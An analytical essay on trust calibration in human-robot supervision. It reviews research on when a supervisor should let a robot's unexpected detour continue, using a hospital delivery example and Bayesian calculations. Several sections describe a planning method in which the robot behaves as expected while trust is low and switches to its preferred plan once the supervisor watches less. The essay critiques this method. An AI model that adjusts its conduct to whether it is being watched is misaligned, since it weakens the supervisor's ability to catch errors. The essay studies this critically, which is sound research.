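# Human-Robot Trust Calibration: When a Supervisor Should Accept a Robot's Unexpected Behaviour

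## The supervisor, the robot and the unexpected action

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a machine to what the machine can do. Most people who study it work in robotics or human factors, the field concerned with how people operate machines. Much of their work is about supervision, where a robot carries out a task and a person is responsible for the result.

Suppose a hospital delivery robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to a ward on the same floor, while a supervisor follows its position on a floor plan and can stop it with a button. It usually takes the east corridor, a route of about 100 metres, but one afternoon it turns west at the junction outside the pharmacy. The supervisor's floor plan shows that the west corridor also leads to the ward, but that route is 160 metres. The robot's map may include something she has not heard about, such as a broken-down bed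 that is blocking the east corridor and leaves the west corridor as the only route. Or the map may be wrong, either because it shows a blockage that a porter cleared hours ago or because it leaves out a flight of steps at the far end of the west corridor. The supervisor cannot tell from the robot's position whether the detour is a good one.

She can make two mistakes. She can stop a robot that is right, leaving the medicines in a corridor until somebody fetches them, or she can let a robot continue when it is wrong, so that the medicines arrive late or the robot goes down the steps. Which mistake is worse depends on the load and the building. No fixed rule avoids both, since a rule of stopping every detour, for example, would also stop the good ones.

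A supervisor's response to an unexpected action is likely to depend on how much she trusts the robot. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a planning method for robots working under a human supervisor. It assumes that a supervisor with high trust is less likely to stop a robot doing something unexpected, since she may believe that the robot has the more accurate picture of the task. Why would high trust lead people to accept a surprise that could just as well be a sign that something has gone wrong? And when are they right to accept it? The first question is about psychology and the second is about justification, and answering one does not answer the other.

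### Two models of one task

A task model is an agent's representation of a task. Planning researchers write it as M = ⟨D, I, G⟩, where I is the starting state, G is the goal, and D, the domain, lists the facts that can hold in the world and the actions that can change them. Each action has preconditions (what must be true before the robot can do it), effects (what becomes true afterwards) and a cost. For example, driving down the east corridor requires the corridor to be clear, takes the robot to the ward, and has a cost of 100 if cost is measured in metres. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from I to G. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a sequence that never reaches the goal has infinite cost.

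The supervisor has a task model too, and hers is the one that generates her expectations. An unexpected plan is a plan that differs from what her model predicts. The planning literature calls such a plan inexplicable, which is a stronger word than the idea needs, because there may be a perfectly good explanation that she happens not to have. Zahedi and Sreedharan give each plan π an explicability score,

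EX(π) = −δ(πᴱ, π),

where πᴱ is the plan the supervisor expects and δ is the distance between the two plans. A common choice for δ is the difference in cost, counted in the supervisor's own model. The detour then scores −60, and the usual route scores 0, the maximum. In the robot's model the figures look quite different. With a bed in the way the east route never reaches the ward, so its cost is infinite, and 160 metres is the cheapest plan there is.

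An explicable plan is one that matches what the supervisor expects, even if it is less efficient for the robot. Suppose the bed only narrows the east corridor, so the robot could pass it slowly. Taking the east corridor would be slower than the detour, but it is what the supervisor expects. The robot could also send her a message about the bed before turning west, which would change her model so that she expects the detour.

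The two models can differ over any part of the task, not just the map. For example, a software update may have enabled the robot to open a fire door, which changes its possible actions, or a dispatcher may have added a second stop, which changes its goal. A supervisor who considers only the map can misread the robot's behaviour in either case.

Neither the supervisor's model of the building nor the robot's is guaranteed to be correct. Zahedi and Sreedharan assume that the robot's model is correct, but acknowledge that it may not be. Under that assumption, the supervisor in the hospital case should let every detour run. Without it, she can infer from the turn west that the two models probably differ, but she cannot yet tell which is closer to the truth.

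### Trust, reliance and deference

In supervision, trust is the supervisor's expectation that the robot will achieve the goal when she would lose something if it failed. This wording follows *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that gave the field its most widely used framework, which defines trust as an attitude under two conditions, uncertainty and vulnerability. There would be very little uncertainty if the robot ran on rails down an empty corridor, and the supervisor would lose nothing by its failure if it carried waste paper, so trust would matter little in either case. A supervisor is vulnerable partly because of her position. *To Monitor Or Not* (2019), which sets up a game-theoretic model of supervision, points out that a person who is accountable for a robot's plan runs a higher risk when she cannot understand the plan and it turns out to be unsafe.

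Some researchers whom Lee and See review instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and others define it as the state of being at risk. Lee and See distinguish these definitions using a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is an attitude and reliance is the behaviour that may follow from it. For the supervisor, reliance means not watching the screen, not pressing the button, or acting on a message from the robot.

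Other things besides trust affect reliance. Lee and See mention workload, a person's confidence in her own abilities, and the effort of using the automation. If the log shows that the supervisor did not stop the robot at the junction, that does not establish that she trusted it, because she may have been on the telephone. She may also stop a robot she trusts completely, because hospital rules require her to stop any robot that leaves its route.

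Deference is narrower than reliance. It means letting the robot's decision stand despite disagreeing with it. A supervisor who has no opinion about the corridors and lets the robot go on relies on it without deferring to it. She defers if she believes that the east corridor is clear but lets the robot go on anyway. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) use a stricter notion, epistemic deference, which means treating another agent's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because it comes from that agent. They say that even this can be rational, particularly where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at something they cannot check, so saying that a supervisor deferred does not by itself criticise her.

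### Calibration, resolution and specificity

The idea that trust in a machine can be too high or too low can be traced fairly clearly to Muir. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, date the start of extensive research to 1987, when Muir published a model of trust between people and machines meant to help calibrate users' trust in decision aids. Kraus (2019), in *The More You Know*, credits Muir with the idea of a calibrated level of trust, one that exactly matches a system's capabilities and actual performance.

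A supervisor's trust is calibrated when it equals the robot's actual chance of success in the situation at hand. Overtrust is trust above that chance, and undertrust (Lee and See call it distrust) is trust below it. Suppose the delivery robot reaches the ward eight times in ten when it leaves its usual route. A supervisor who is practically certain that the detour will work overtrusts the robot, and one who gives it even odds undertrusts it. A supervisor with calibrated trust who allows every detour will still see about two in ten fail, so a failure does not by itself prove that she trusted the robot too much.

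*Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, quotes a definition of overtrust from Wagner and co-authors that covers underestimating either the chance of a failure or the loss it would bring. It seems better to treat these errors separately. A supervisor can judge the chance of failure correctly and still not know that the box holds a drug a patient needs within ten minutes, and more information about the robot's reliability would not help her.

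In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined terms for the behaviour that goes with poor calibration. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and they name false alarms as a common cause. A supervisor who lets bad detours run because she no longer considers stopping them is misusing the robot. A supervisor who has seen it halt for imaginary obstacles all week, and now sends a porter with the medicines, has moved towards disuse. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term abuse, which means that designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on human performance. A hospital that gives one supervisor forty robots to watch would be an example. They argue that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

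Lee and See open their review with real cases of people trusting automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

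Lee and See described in finer detail than earlier work how trust can fail to match capability. They distinguished calibration, the match between trust and capability, from resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose the hospital has a new robot that completes 99 deliveries in 100 and an old one that completes 70. A supervisor whose trust is about 85 per cent for both has poor resolution, because she is close to right on average but wrong about each robot.

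Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. Functional specificity means, for example, trusting the robot's steering more or less than its map. Temporal specificity means that trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, including those caused by a change in the situation. This part of the framework bears most directly on the turn west. Suppose that over 100 deliveries the robot kept to its usual route 90 times and always arrived, and left it 10 times and arrived 8 times. Its overall success rate is 98%, but its rate off the usual route is 80%. A supervisor who applies the overall rate to the detour overtrusts the robot by 18 percentage points, although her trust is perfectly calibrated to the record as a whole.

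Lee and See also name three kinds of information on which trust rests. Performance is what the automation does and has done, such as the delivery record. Process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. A supervisor who knows only the record has little evidence to judge by at the junction, since the record consists mostly of trips down the east corridor. If she also knows that the route planner leaves the usual route only when a sensor reports an obstacle, she can narrow the question to whether the sensor is right. And if she knows that the designers never meant the robot to run during building works, she has a reason for doubt that the record does not show.

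None of this has produced an agreed standard. Mehrotra and colleagues found no single definition of appropriate trust in the literature they reviewed, and they note that researchers often confuse appropriate trust with appropriate reliance.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means watching an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes justify. The supervisor who turns away from the floor plan during a week of building works, when corridors close without notice, is complacent even if every delivery arrives. Looking away can be reasonable if the robot almost never fails and carries only linen, because she may have better uses for her time. Aroyo and colleagues distinguish complacency, a lack of vigilance, from overtrust, which they consider more active because the person assumes a capability that the robot lacks.

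Automation bias means following a machine's output despite available and correct evidence against it. Suppose the robot reports a blockage in the east corridor, but a camera there shows that the way is clear. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong form of the bias. In the weak form, the supervisor never opens the camera feed, although she easily could. They regard this as a kind of negligence and accept that it overlaps with complacency. In the strong form, she opens the feed, sees an empty corridor, and still lets the robot continue west.

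Both forms require contrary evidence that she can access. Without a camera, she could make the same decision with the same bad result and show no automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues require information that a person in her role, with her expertise, could recognise as contradictory if she made the effort. A feed that takes fifteen minutes and an administrator's password to open would not count.

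## How trust affects watching and stopping the robot

A supervisor's trust can affect whether she watches the robot at all and, if she sees it do something unexpected, whether she stops it. Zahedi and Sreedharan built their planning method around these two decisions. Their robot chooses between doing what the supervisor expects and doing what is most efficient. It decides by predicting how likely she is to watch, when she would stop it, and how her trust would change afterwards.

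### Two decisions and one number for trust

The method has two layers. In the lower layer, the robot plans a single task. It has its own task model, Mᴿ, and an estimate of the model the supervisor believes it is using, Mᴿₕ. It uses Mᴿₕ to calculate each plan's explicability score. In the upper layer, the robot tracks the supervisor's trust across a series of tasks.

Zahedi and Sreedharan model trust as a number between 0 and 1, divided into levels. Their study used four, with boundaries at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. They assume that the robot knows the current level, perhaps because it asks the supervisor. At level i the supervisor watches with probability ω(i), which falls as trust rises. If she watches and sees an unexpected plan, she can stop the robot. She stops it earlier when her trust is lower or the plan is more unexpected. The robot has a mapping from each trust level and plan to the point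 at which she would probably stop it.

Zahedi and Sreedharan define trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability, and they treat not watching the robot and not stopping it as two ways of accepting vulnerability. They expect a trusting supervisor to hold back from pressing the stop button because people "may believe the robot may have a more accurate model of the task", a reason they give only in a parenthesis. In the hospital, the supervisor sees the robot turn west, remembers weeks of good deliveries, and supposes that it has detected something in the east corridor.

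The model contains a number for trust and a single task model for the supervisor, but no probability that the robot's map is better than hers. When Zahedi and Sreedharan calculate the cost of an unexpected plan, they expect a supervisor who is watching to stop it at some point, however much she trusts the robot. High trust may delay the stop, but it helps the robot mainly by making her less likely to watch. The calculation almost entirely leaves out the possibility that she watches the whole detour and lets it finish.

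A later paper from the same group made room for her. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, separate the supervisor's own idea of how to do the task from the set of models she thinks the robot might have. She gives each model M in that set a probability, and her trust depends on

P(success) = Σ P(success | M) × P(M).

Suppose a supervisor is 70% sure that the delivery robot has an up-to-date map and 30% sure that it has an old one. The robot would succeed 95% of the time with the up-to-date map and half the time with the old one. Her expectation of success is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.82. On this account, appropriate trust is the same as calibrated trust.

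### How trust moves from one level to the next

The 2023 planning model has simpler rules. If the robot carries out a perfectly explicable plan, the supervisor's trust rises by one level, or stays where it is if it is already at the top. An unexpected plan π has three possible results at any level below the top:

- trust rises one level with probability 1 − ω(i)
- trust stays the same with probability ω(i) × p(π)
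- trust falls one level with probability ω(i) × (1 − p(π))

The quantity p(π) is the probability that the supervisor keeps her trust in the robot after seeing its plan, and it is higher for plans closer to what she expects. Under the first rule, an unexpected plan can raise her trust when she is not watching. She was on the telephone during the detour, so when the medicines arrived, she learned only that the robot had succeeded without her help.

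Zahedi and Sreedharan estimated the watching probabilities from their study participants. They left out those who had supervised the trust-aware robot, to avoid favouring their own method. The estimates were 0.721, 0.638, 0.523 and 0.233, from the lowest trust level to the highest. In their implementation, they set p(π) to zero for the plan that is optimal for the robot, so that a supervisor who sees it always loses trust. With these values, the rules give the following probabilities for an unexpected plan.

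| Trust level | Supervisor watches | Trust rises | Trust stays | Trust falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.721 | 0.279 | 0.721 | no lower level |
| 2 | 0.638 | 0.362 | 0 | 0.638 |
| 3 | 0.523 | 0.477 | 0 | 0.523 |
| 4 (highest) | 0.233 | no higher level | 0.767 | 0.233 |

At level 2, a surprise from the robot is nearly twice as likely to lower trust as to raise it. At level 4, about three in four surprises leave trust unchanged because nobody sees them.

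Most of the fall in watching comes between the third and fourth trust levels. A companion paper, *Modeling the Interplay between Human Trust and Monitoring* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2022), deals only with the relationship between trust and watching, and Zahedi's doctoral dissertation, *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction* (2023), gives the details. From 558 pairs of trust scores and decisions, she estimated watching rates of 0.673, 0.628, 0.565 and 0.282, which is much the same pattern. The correlation was −0.21, a real but weak relationship in which trust accounts for about 4% of the variation in whether people watched. Even if a robot had an exact measure of a supervisor's trust, its predictions of whether she was watching would still often be wrong.

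### Why the robot starts with the expected plan

The robot chooses a plan for each trust level so as to keep its expected total cost low over the whole series of tasks, with later costs counting for somewhat less than earlier ones. It has three options. One is the cheapest explicable plan, if necessary with an explanation. The optimal plan is the cheapest in the robot's own model, whatever she expects. A balanced plan lies between the two in both cost and explicability. The expected cost of a plan π at level i is

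C(i, π) = (1 − ω(i)) × (full cost of π) + ω(i) × (cost of π when she watches).

If the supervisor watches the robot carry out an unexpected plan, the total cost is the cost of the steps it completes before she stops it, plus a penalty for not reaching the goal.

In the study, the robot had a different errand at each trust level, such as fetching coffee, and its map of the office differed from the one the participants saw. Most steps cost 1, but clearing or crossing rubble could cost as much as 245.

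| Errand and trust level | Expected route, participant's map | Robot's cheapest route, participant's map | Expected route, robot's map | Robot's cheapest route, robot's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | impossible | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | impossible | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 11 | impossible | 17 | 8 |
| 4 | 13 | 19 | 500 | 19 |

At level 1, the shortest route saves two steps only if the participant is not watching, which happens 28% of the time. If she is watching, she stops the robot. For that round alone, the route she expects is better if a stop counts as more than about 9 steps. Taking it also raises her trust, which reduces the number of steps counted in later rounds.

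At level 4, by contrast, the robot does better to take the shortest route. Behaving as expected cannot raise trust any further, and the expected route takes 500 steps, while the shortest takes 19. The participant also watches less than a quarter of the time, so the penalty for being stopped would have to exceed 2,000 steps before the expected route became the better choice for that round. The robot therefore behaves as expected in the early rounds to build trust, then takes the shortest route once trust is high enough.

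The trust level at which the robot switches from the expected plan to the lowest-cost one depends on the task. Zahedi and Sreedharan varied the watching rates, the order of the errands and the weight given to later costs. In most settings, the robot took the expected route at levels 1 and 2 and the lowest-cost route at levels 3 and 4. The policy was more cautious in a simulated Mars mission, where the rover took its lowest-cost plan only at the highest level of trust. The astronaut supervising the rover does not know that it can now carry several kinds of sample at once. For one errand, the astronaut expects the rover to empty its store between two metal samples, which it does not need to do. Starting from the lowest level of trust, the rover's expected total cost was 179.34, compared with 415.89 for a rover that always did what the astronaut expected.

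Running the office policy forward with the measured watching rates suggests that a supervisor's trust would eventually be at level 4 in about 57% of rounds, level 3 in 28% and level 2 in 15%. The robot would take its most efficient route in about 85% of rounds, and she would see it do so in about 28%. If a robot took that route from the start, its supervisors' trust would diverge. In the long run, their trust would be at the lowest level in 42% of rounds, at the highest in 26%, and in between in the rest. Supervisors at both extremes would have identical robots, but those with the highest trust would have happened to look away.

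### The study

Zahedi and Sreedharan recruited 79 people, mostly students of computer science and engineering, and had each supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. In the trust-aware condition (24 people), the robot followed the office policy described above. In the other conditions, it always took the expected route (18 people), always took its most efficient route (17), or chose between the two at random (20).

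At the start of each round participants chose between watching the robot and labelling pictures for extra points. If they watched, they saw the robot's moves one step at a time on their own map and could stop it at any step. The instructions in the paper's appendix give these payoffs:

| Participant's choice | Robot reaches the goal | Robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| Label pictures | +200 | −100 |
| Watch and let the robot finish | +100 | −200 |
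| Watch and stop the robot | +50 | +50 |

These figures determine how confident a participant should be before letting an odd-looking plan continue. Little money was at stake. Everyone received $10 and, according to the instructions, could earn at most $2 more from points, although the main text describes a more generous bonus of one cent a point.

After each round, the participants learned whether the robot had reached its goal and rated from 0 to 10 how predictable it was, how far they could count on it, how much faith they had that it would cope with similar situations, and how much they trusted it overall. The average of the four ratings, divided by 10, was the trust score, which determined the next errand.

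By the last round, average trust was 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.546 with the random one and 0.385 with the one that always took its most efficient route. Trust in the trust-aware robot rose significantly between the first and last rounds, while trust in the other two hardly changed. Trust also rose with the robot that always behaved as expected, and that rise was larger relative to its spread than the rise with the trust-aware robot. Zahedi and Sreedharan found no significant difference between the two rises and took this to mean that their method builds trust about as well and far more efficiently. With so few people in the comparison, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

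The cost measure added the robot's steps to the minutes participants spent watching, at about three minutes a round. It averaged 155.97 for the trust-aware robot and 3,170.20 for the robot that always took the expected route.

### What the results can support

Zahedi and Sreedharan excluded people who watched in three rounds or fewer from the results because they had seen too little of the robot to form a view of its behaviour. The reason is sensible, but people with high trust watch less in this study, so the rule is likely to remove the most trusting. Someone who stayed at the highest trust level and watched at the measured rate of 0.233 would have about an 81% chance of watching in three or fewer of ten rounds, compared with under 1% for someone at the lowest level. The rule would also remove people who had no special trust in the robot and just wanted the points for labelling pictures.

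The paper's test statistics imply that 52 of the 79 people remained after the exclusions: 18 with the trust-aware robot, 10 with the always-expected one, 13 with the always-cheapest one and 11 with the random one. By these counts, the random group lost nearly half its members and the trust-aware group lost a quarter. The trust scores therefore describe people who kept checking, and mostly leave out supervisors who stopped checking because they trusted the robot.

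The cost result depends heavily on the fourth errand. In the first three, the expected route takes 2, 6 and 9 more steps than the cheapest. In the fourth it takes 481 more, and a robot that always does what people expect will meet that errand repeatedly, because it wins their trust. Six rounds of it take 3,000 steps, close to the entire average for that condition. If the expected route had taken twice as many steps as the cheapest, roughly as in the second and third errands, the same six rounds would have taken 228. A hospital could well have a corridor as bad as the fourth errand, and a robot that drove into the obstruction to avoid surprising anyone would be a poor one, but the size of the saving here comes from the map that Zahedi and Sreedharan drew.

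The statistics for this comparison are also inconsistent. The standard deviation for the always-expected condition is 4,044.63. If that is the spread across participants, the t statistic should be roughly 2 to 4 for groups of this size, but the paper reports 9.63, so one of the figures is probably wrong. The paper also does not report a more useful test, which would compare costs with those of the robot that always took its lowest-cost route. Only that test could show whether later savings outweighed the cost of earning trust in the early rounds.

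The trust result is firmer, but it supports only a fairly modest claim. One of the four questions asks how predictable the robot is, so a robot that behaves unpredictably scores lower on it even with a participant who is sure that the coffee will arrive. The difference from the random robot is significant (p = 0.032 in a one-tailed test), and the difference from the always-cheapest robot is larger. However, when Zahedi and Sreedharan compared the change in trust over time, the second difference was no longer significant (p = 0.096) unless they removed a possible outlier. The results support the claim that people trust a robot more if it has mostly done what they expected, but they don't establish whether that trust makes people accept a surprise.

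### Whether trusting people stopped the robot less often

The paper does not report how often participants who watched an unexpected plan pressed the stop button, or how this varied with their trust. Zahedi's dissertation, which covers the same study at greater length, does not report this either. Participants were also not asked whether they thought the robot's map was better than their own, so the belief that the robot knows more is an assumption of the model that the study did not measure.

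The instructions included a note beside the map saying that the robot might be "sensing or believing something you don't", though this was not necessarily true. Another note said that the robot should take the shortest path. Participants who let a strange route continue may have been trusting the robot or following the first note, and those who stopped it may have been following the second.

Even a table of stopping rates would have been hard to interpret, because each trust level was paired with a different errand. In the first three errands, the robot's optimal route was impossible on the participant's map. In the fourth, it was possible but took 19 steps instead of the 13 she expected, much like the detour down the west corridor. The participants with the highest trust therefore saw the least surprising behaviour. If they had stopped the robot less often, the reason could have been either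 their trust or the route.

*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), from another laboratory, provides better evidence on stopping. Students supervised a simulated robot arm that took objects from grocery shelves. The robot succeeded in 97% of its attempts when the way was clear and 75% when there were obstacles. The students could interrupt before an attempt and collect the object themselves with a joystick. They scored 3 points when the robot succeeded, lost 4 when it failed, and scored nothing for interrupting.

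Mangalindan and colleagues estimated the probability that a supervisor lets the robot go ahead, using the behaviour of 33 people over 71 trials each. Trust made almost no difference on easy trials, where failure was unlikely. The probability was 1 when trust was high and 0.97 when it was low. On hard trials, where failure was a real possibility, it fell from 0.94 when trust was high to 0.43 when trust was low. The robot's attempt on a hard trial was still worth 1.25 points on average, so people who interrupted it usually gave up points.

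These estimates are indirect, because trust in this study is a hidden state that a statistical model infers from the course of the trials, including the interruptions themselves. Some connection between low trust and interrupting is therefore built in. The inferred state rose with survey answers that the researchers had not used to fit the model, which is reassuring. But nobody rated their trust below 3 out of 10, and the figure of 0.43 has a standard error of about 0.15. The task also differed from the one in the hospital. The students were judging whether a robot could manage a difficult reach, and the robot had not departed from a plan they expected. The study supports the link between trust and stopping, but it did not test whether people assume that a robot behaving unexpectedly has better information than they do.

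It also casts doubt on the assumption in Zahedi and Sreedharan's planning model that trust goes up a level every time the robot does what the supervisor expects. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated that a success on an easy trial never restored low trust, while a success on a hard trial restored it with probability 0.64. If that holds more widely, a robot cannot regain a doubtful supervisor's trust just by doing something easy, such as driving down the usual corridor. Zahedi points out in her dissertation that an explicable plan need not raise trust, since a person may expect the robot to perform badly. A robot that meets that expectation is predictable, but the person still has no reason to rely on it.

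### The assumption that the robot is right

The assumption that the robot's model is correct affects the rules for trust as well as the costs. An unexpected plan raises trust when the supervisor isn't watching, because the robot always reaches its goal. The assumption also limits what the study can show. Both routes on the robot's map led to the goal, so anyone who stopped the robot was interrupting a plan that would have worked. More trust could therefore only help, and no participant could have overtrusted the robot's ability to finish its errand.

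Zahedi and Sreedharan write that if the robot's model is correct, it is acceptable for the robot to work towards complete trust, since no catastrophe can happen because the supervisor isn't watching. But the robot may have learned its model from data and be explicitly uncertain about it, or a designer may have added some uncertainty on purpose.

Their remedy for such cases is to include failure in the robot's calculation. When nobody is watching, the robot should assume a small probability that its plan will fail, with a large penalty and a rapid loss of trust if it does. With suitable values, the robot would no longer aim for complete trust, because a supervisor who never watches would expose it to that penalty.

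Suppose the delivery robot estimates a 2% chance that its plan will fail, an uncaught failure would mean a loss equivalent to 10,000 steps, and a watching supervisor would always prevent it. Each unwatched trip then has an expected loss of 200 steps. The supervisor leaves 76.7% of trips unwatched at level 4 and 47.7% at level 3, so the expected loss per trip is about 153 steps at level 4 and 95 at level 3. But she also stops more detours at level 3. If the task is the same at both levels, the robot does better with the less trusting supervisor whenever the loss from a stop is less than 200 steps.

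Zahedi and Sreedharan mention this remedy in a single remark and did not test it. It should work for a robot that can estimate fairly well how often its map is wrong. But a robot that relies on an old map and assigns no probability to the map being out of date, like the hospital robot whose map leaves out the steps at the end of the west corridor, would calculate an expected loss of zero and go on building trust as before.

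## What an unexpected action tells the supervisor

Zahedi and Sreedharan assume that the robot's model is correct. Without that assumption, the turn west has three possible explanations. The robot may have information the supervisor doesn't, it may be mistaken, or it may be pursuing a different goal, such as an extra stop at the X-ray department.

At the junction, these three explanations look the same on her floor plan. They differ in how likely each was beforehand and in how often each would make the robot turn west. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the two. Suppose that on any trip there is a 4% chance that the robot knows of a real blockage, a 2% chance that its map is wrong and a 1% chance that it has an extra stop. (All the hospital figures in this section are invented.) Suppose also that it turns west on 90%, 50% and 40% of such trips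 respectively, and never on any others. Out of 100 trips, that gives an average of 3.6 turns west because of a real blockage, 1 because of a wrong map and 0.4 because of an extra stop. The total is 5 turns, so when she sees the robot turn west, the probabilities of the three explanations are 72%, 20% and 8%.

The robot's next action can change these probabilities a great deal. Suppose it waits outside the X-ray department for a minute, which it does on half the trips with an extra stop and on 1% of other trips. The probability of a different goal then rises from 8% to about 81%.

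A different goal may be acceptable, since the hospital may want the extra stop. Below, a plan is right if it delivers the medicines as the supervisor needs and wrong if it doesn't, whether because of a bad map or an unwanted goal.

### How much one surprise should lower trust

Let t be the supervisor's trust before the junction, meaning the probability she gives to the robot's plan being right. Let r be the proportion of right plans that surprise her, and w the proportion of wrong plans that do. Then

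P(right | surprise) = r × t / (r × t + w × (1 − t)).

Suppose right plans surprise the supervisor 5% of the time and wrong plans 60% of the time, and her trust that a plan is right is 0.95. In 10,000 trips, 475 of the 9,500 right plans and 300 of the 500 wrong plans would surprise her. So 475 of the 775 surprises, or about 61%, would come from right plans.

| Trust before the surprise | Chance the plan is right, if right plans surprise her 5% of the time | Chance the plan is right, if right plans surprise her 40% of the time |
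|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.985 |

With the 5% figure, a supervisor who expects the robot to be right four times in five should conclude from the detour that the robot is probably wrong. A surprising plan is more likely right than wrong only if her trust is above about 0.92. Whether that is enough to let the robot continue depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

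Small differences in trust can also matter much more after a surprise than before it. Supervisors with trust of 0.95 and 0.99 would behave almost identically on an ordinary trip, but after the surprise the first should be seriously worried and the second only slightly.

A supervisor with good records of past deliveries can skip the formula and use the robot's success rate when it leaves its usual route, which was 8 in 10 in the earlier example. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since 8 of the 98 right plans and both wrong plans surprised her. Ten detours are a small sample, however, and one more failure among them would have lowered the estimate to 70%.

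### How often the supervisor's own map is wrong

The 5% figure describes the supervisor more than the robot. It is low only if she knows the building well enough to predict what a right plan will look like. If her floor plan is out of date, right plans might surprise her 40% of the time, and the same turn by the same robot should lower her trust only from 0.95 to about 0.93. How much a surprise should lower her trust therefore depends on how often her own model is wrong, and she cannot work that out from her trust in the robot.

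A supervisor with a poor floor plan has good reason not to be alarmed when a hospital robot takes a detour. But the poor floor plan also makes her less useful as a safeguard, because she has little way of telling a bad detour from a good one. A hospital that relies on her to catch the robot's mistakes would benefit from updating her floor plan.

Some actions are also more surprising than others. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, describe an observer who considers several possible models of a robot. In one common version of their approach, a plan becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. They add a model for the possibility that the observer doesn't understand the robot at all. Under this model, every behaviour is equally likely, as if the robot were acting at random. The observer initially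 gives this model a low probability.

Suppose the supervisor is 99% sure that she understands the robot, and that every extra 10 metres makes a route about 2.7 times less likely. A robot acting at random would take the west corridor one time in ten. If the robot takes that corridor when it is 60 metres longer than the usual route, the probability that she doesn't understand the robot rises from 1% to about 29%. If the corridor is 120 metres longer, the probability rises to more than 99%. The choice should also surprise her more if the robot ignored a third route that was only 10 metres longer than usual.

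Sreedharan and colleagues use the special model for malfunctions, for goals the observer hasn't considered and for unfamiliarity with the robot, so a high probability for it measures how puzzled she is, not whether the robot is wrong. Their later paper, *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021), adds that people may form new hypotheses about a robot after it does something unexpected. For example, the supervisor may not have thought of a broken-down bed until she saw the turn.

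### Move 37

Experts can also misjudge an unexpected action. In March 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Hassabis (2026), who led the team that built AlphaGo, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that the move proved decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. A contributor to the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37?*, who is not an expert player, says that stronger modern programs rate the move as very good but not the best available, and that it had little effect on the match. Both accounts imply that the move was sound and the commentators' first impression was wrong.

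Some people had already begun to doubt the commentary after the first game. In *Four More Games*, Kierulf (2016) noted that a professional had called AlphaGo's 80th move slack, and wondered whether the program had calculated that it was winning and was only reducing its risk. A supervisor does the same when she raises her estimate from 5% to 40%. If a program plays better than the experts, their judgement of its moves is a less reliable way to find its mistakes.

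Three days after move 37, however, AlphaGo made a real mistake. In the fourth game, its move 79 was a bad answer to a clever move by Lee, and it lost. NPR's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and that the estimate dropped only at move 87. An observer who had learned from move 37 to give AlphaGo the benefit of the doubt would have been misled, and the program's own estimate would not have helped. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond, a commentator, later concluded that Lee's move did not work, and that DeepMind's team was still trying to understand why AlphaGo had gone wrong.

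Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) describes an early move in the fifth game as looking like a mistake but possibly creative. AlphaGo won that game, but the win doesn't settle whether the move was good. People remember move 37 of the second game because it turned out well, so it is good evidence that a surprising move can be right but poor evidence of how often that happens.

### How high trust absorbs a surprise

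The supervisor expected the robot to go east because she believed two things, that its navigation was sound and that the east corridor was clear. The turn west suggests that at least one of these beliefs is false, but it doesn't show which. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses a formula from Strevens to show how a rational person would divide the blame. If h is the belief that the navigation is sound and a is the belief that the corridor is clear, then

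P(h | surprise) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h)).

Suppose she was 90% sure that the corridor was clear, whatever the state of the robot.

| Belief that the navigation is sound, before | After the turn | Belief that the corridor is clear, before | After the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

She mostly blames the robot in the first row and her own belief about the corridor in the last. The formula lowers trust in the robot rather sharply, because it sets the probability that a robot with faulty navigation would have turned west at 1. Even so, a supervisor who starts with very high trust keeps nearly all of it and comes to believe that something is blocking the corridor.

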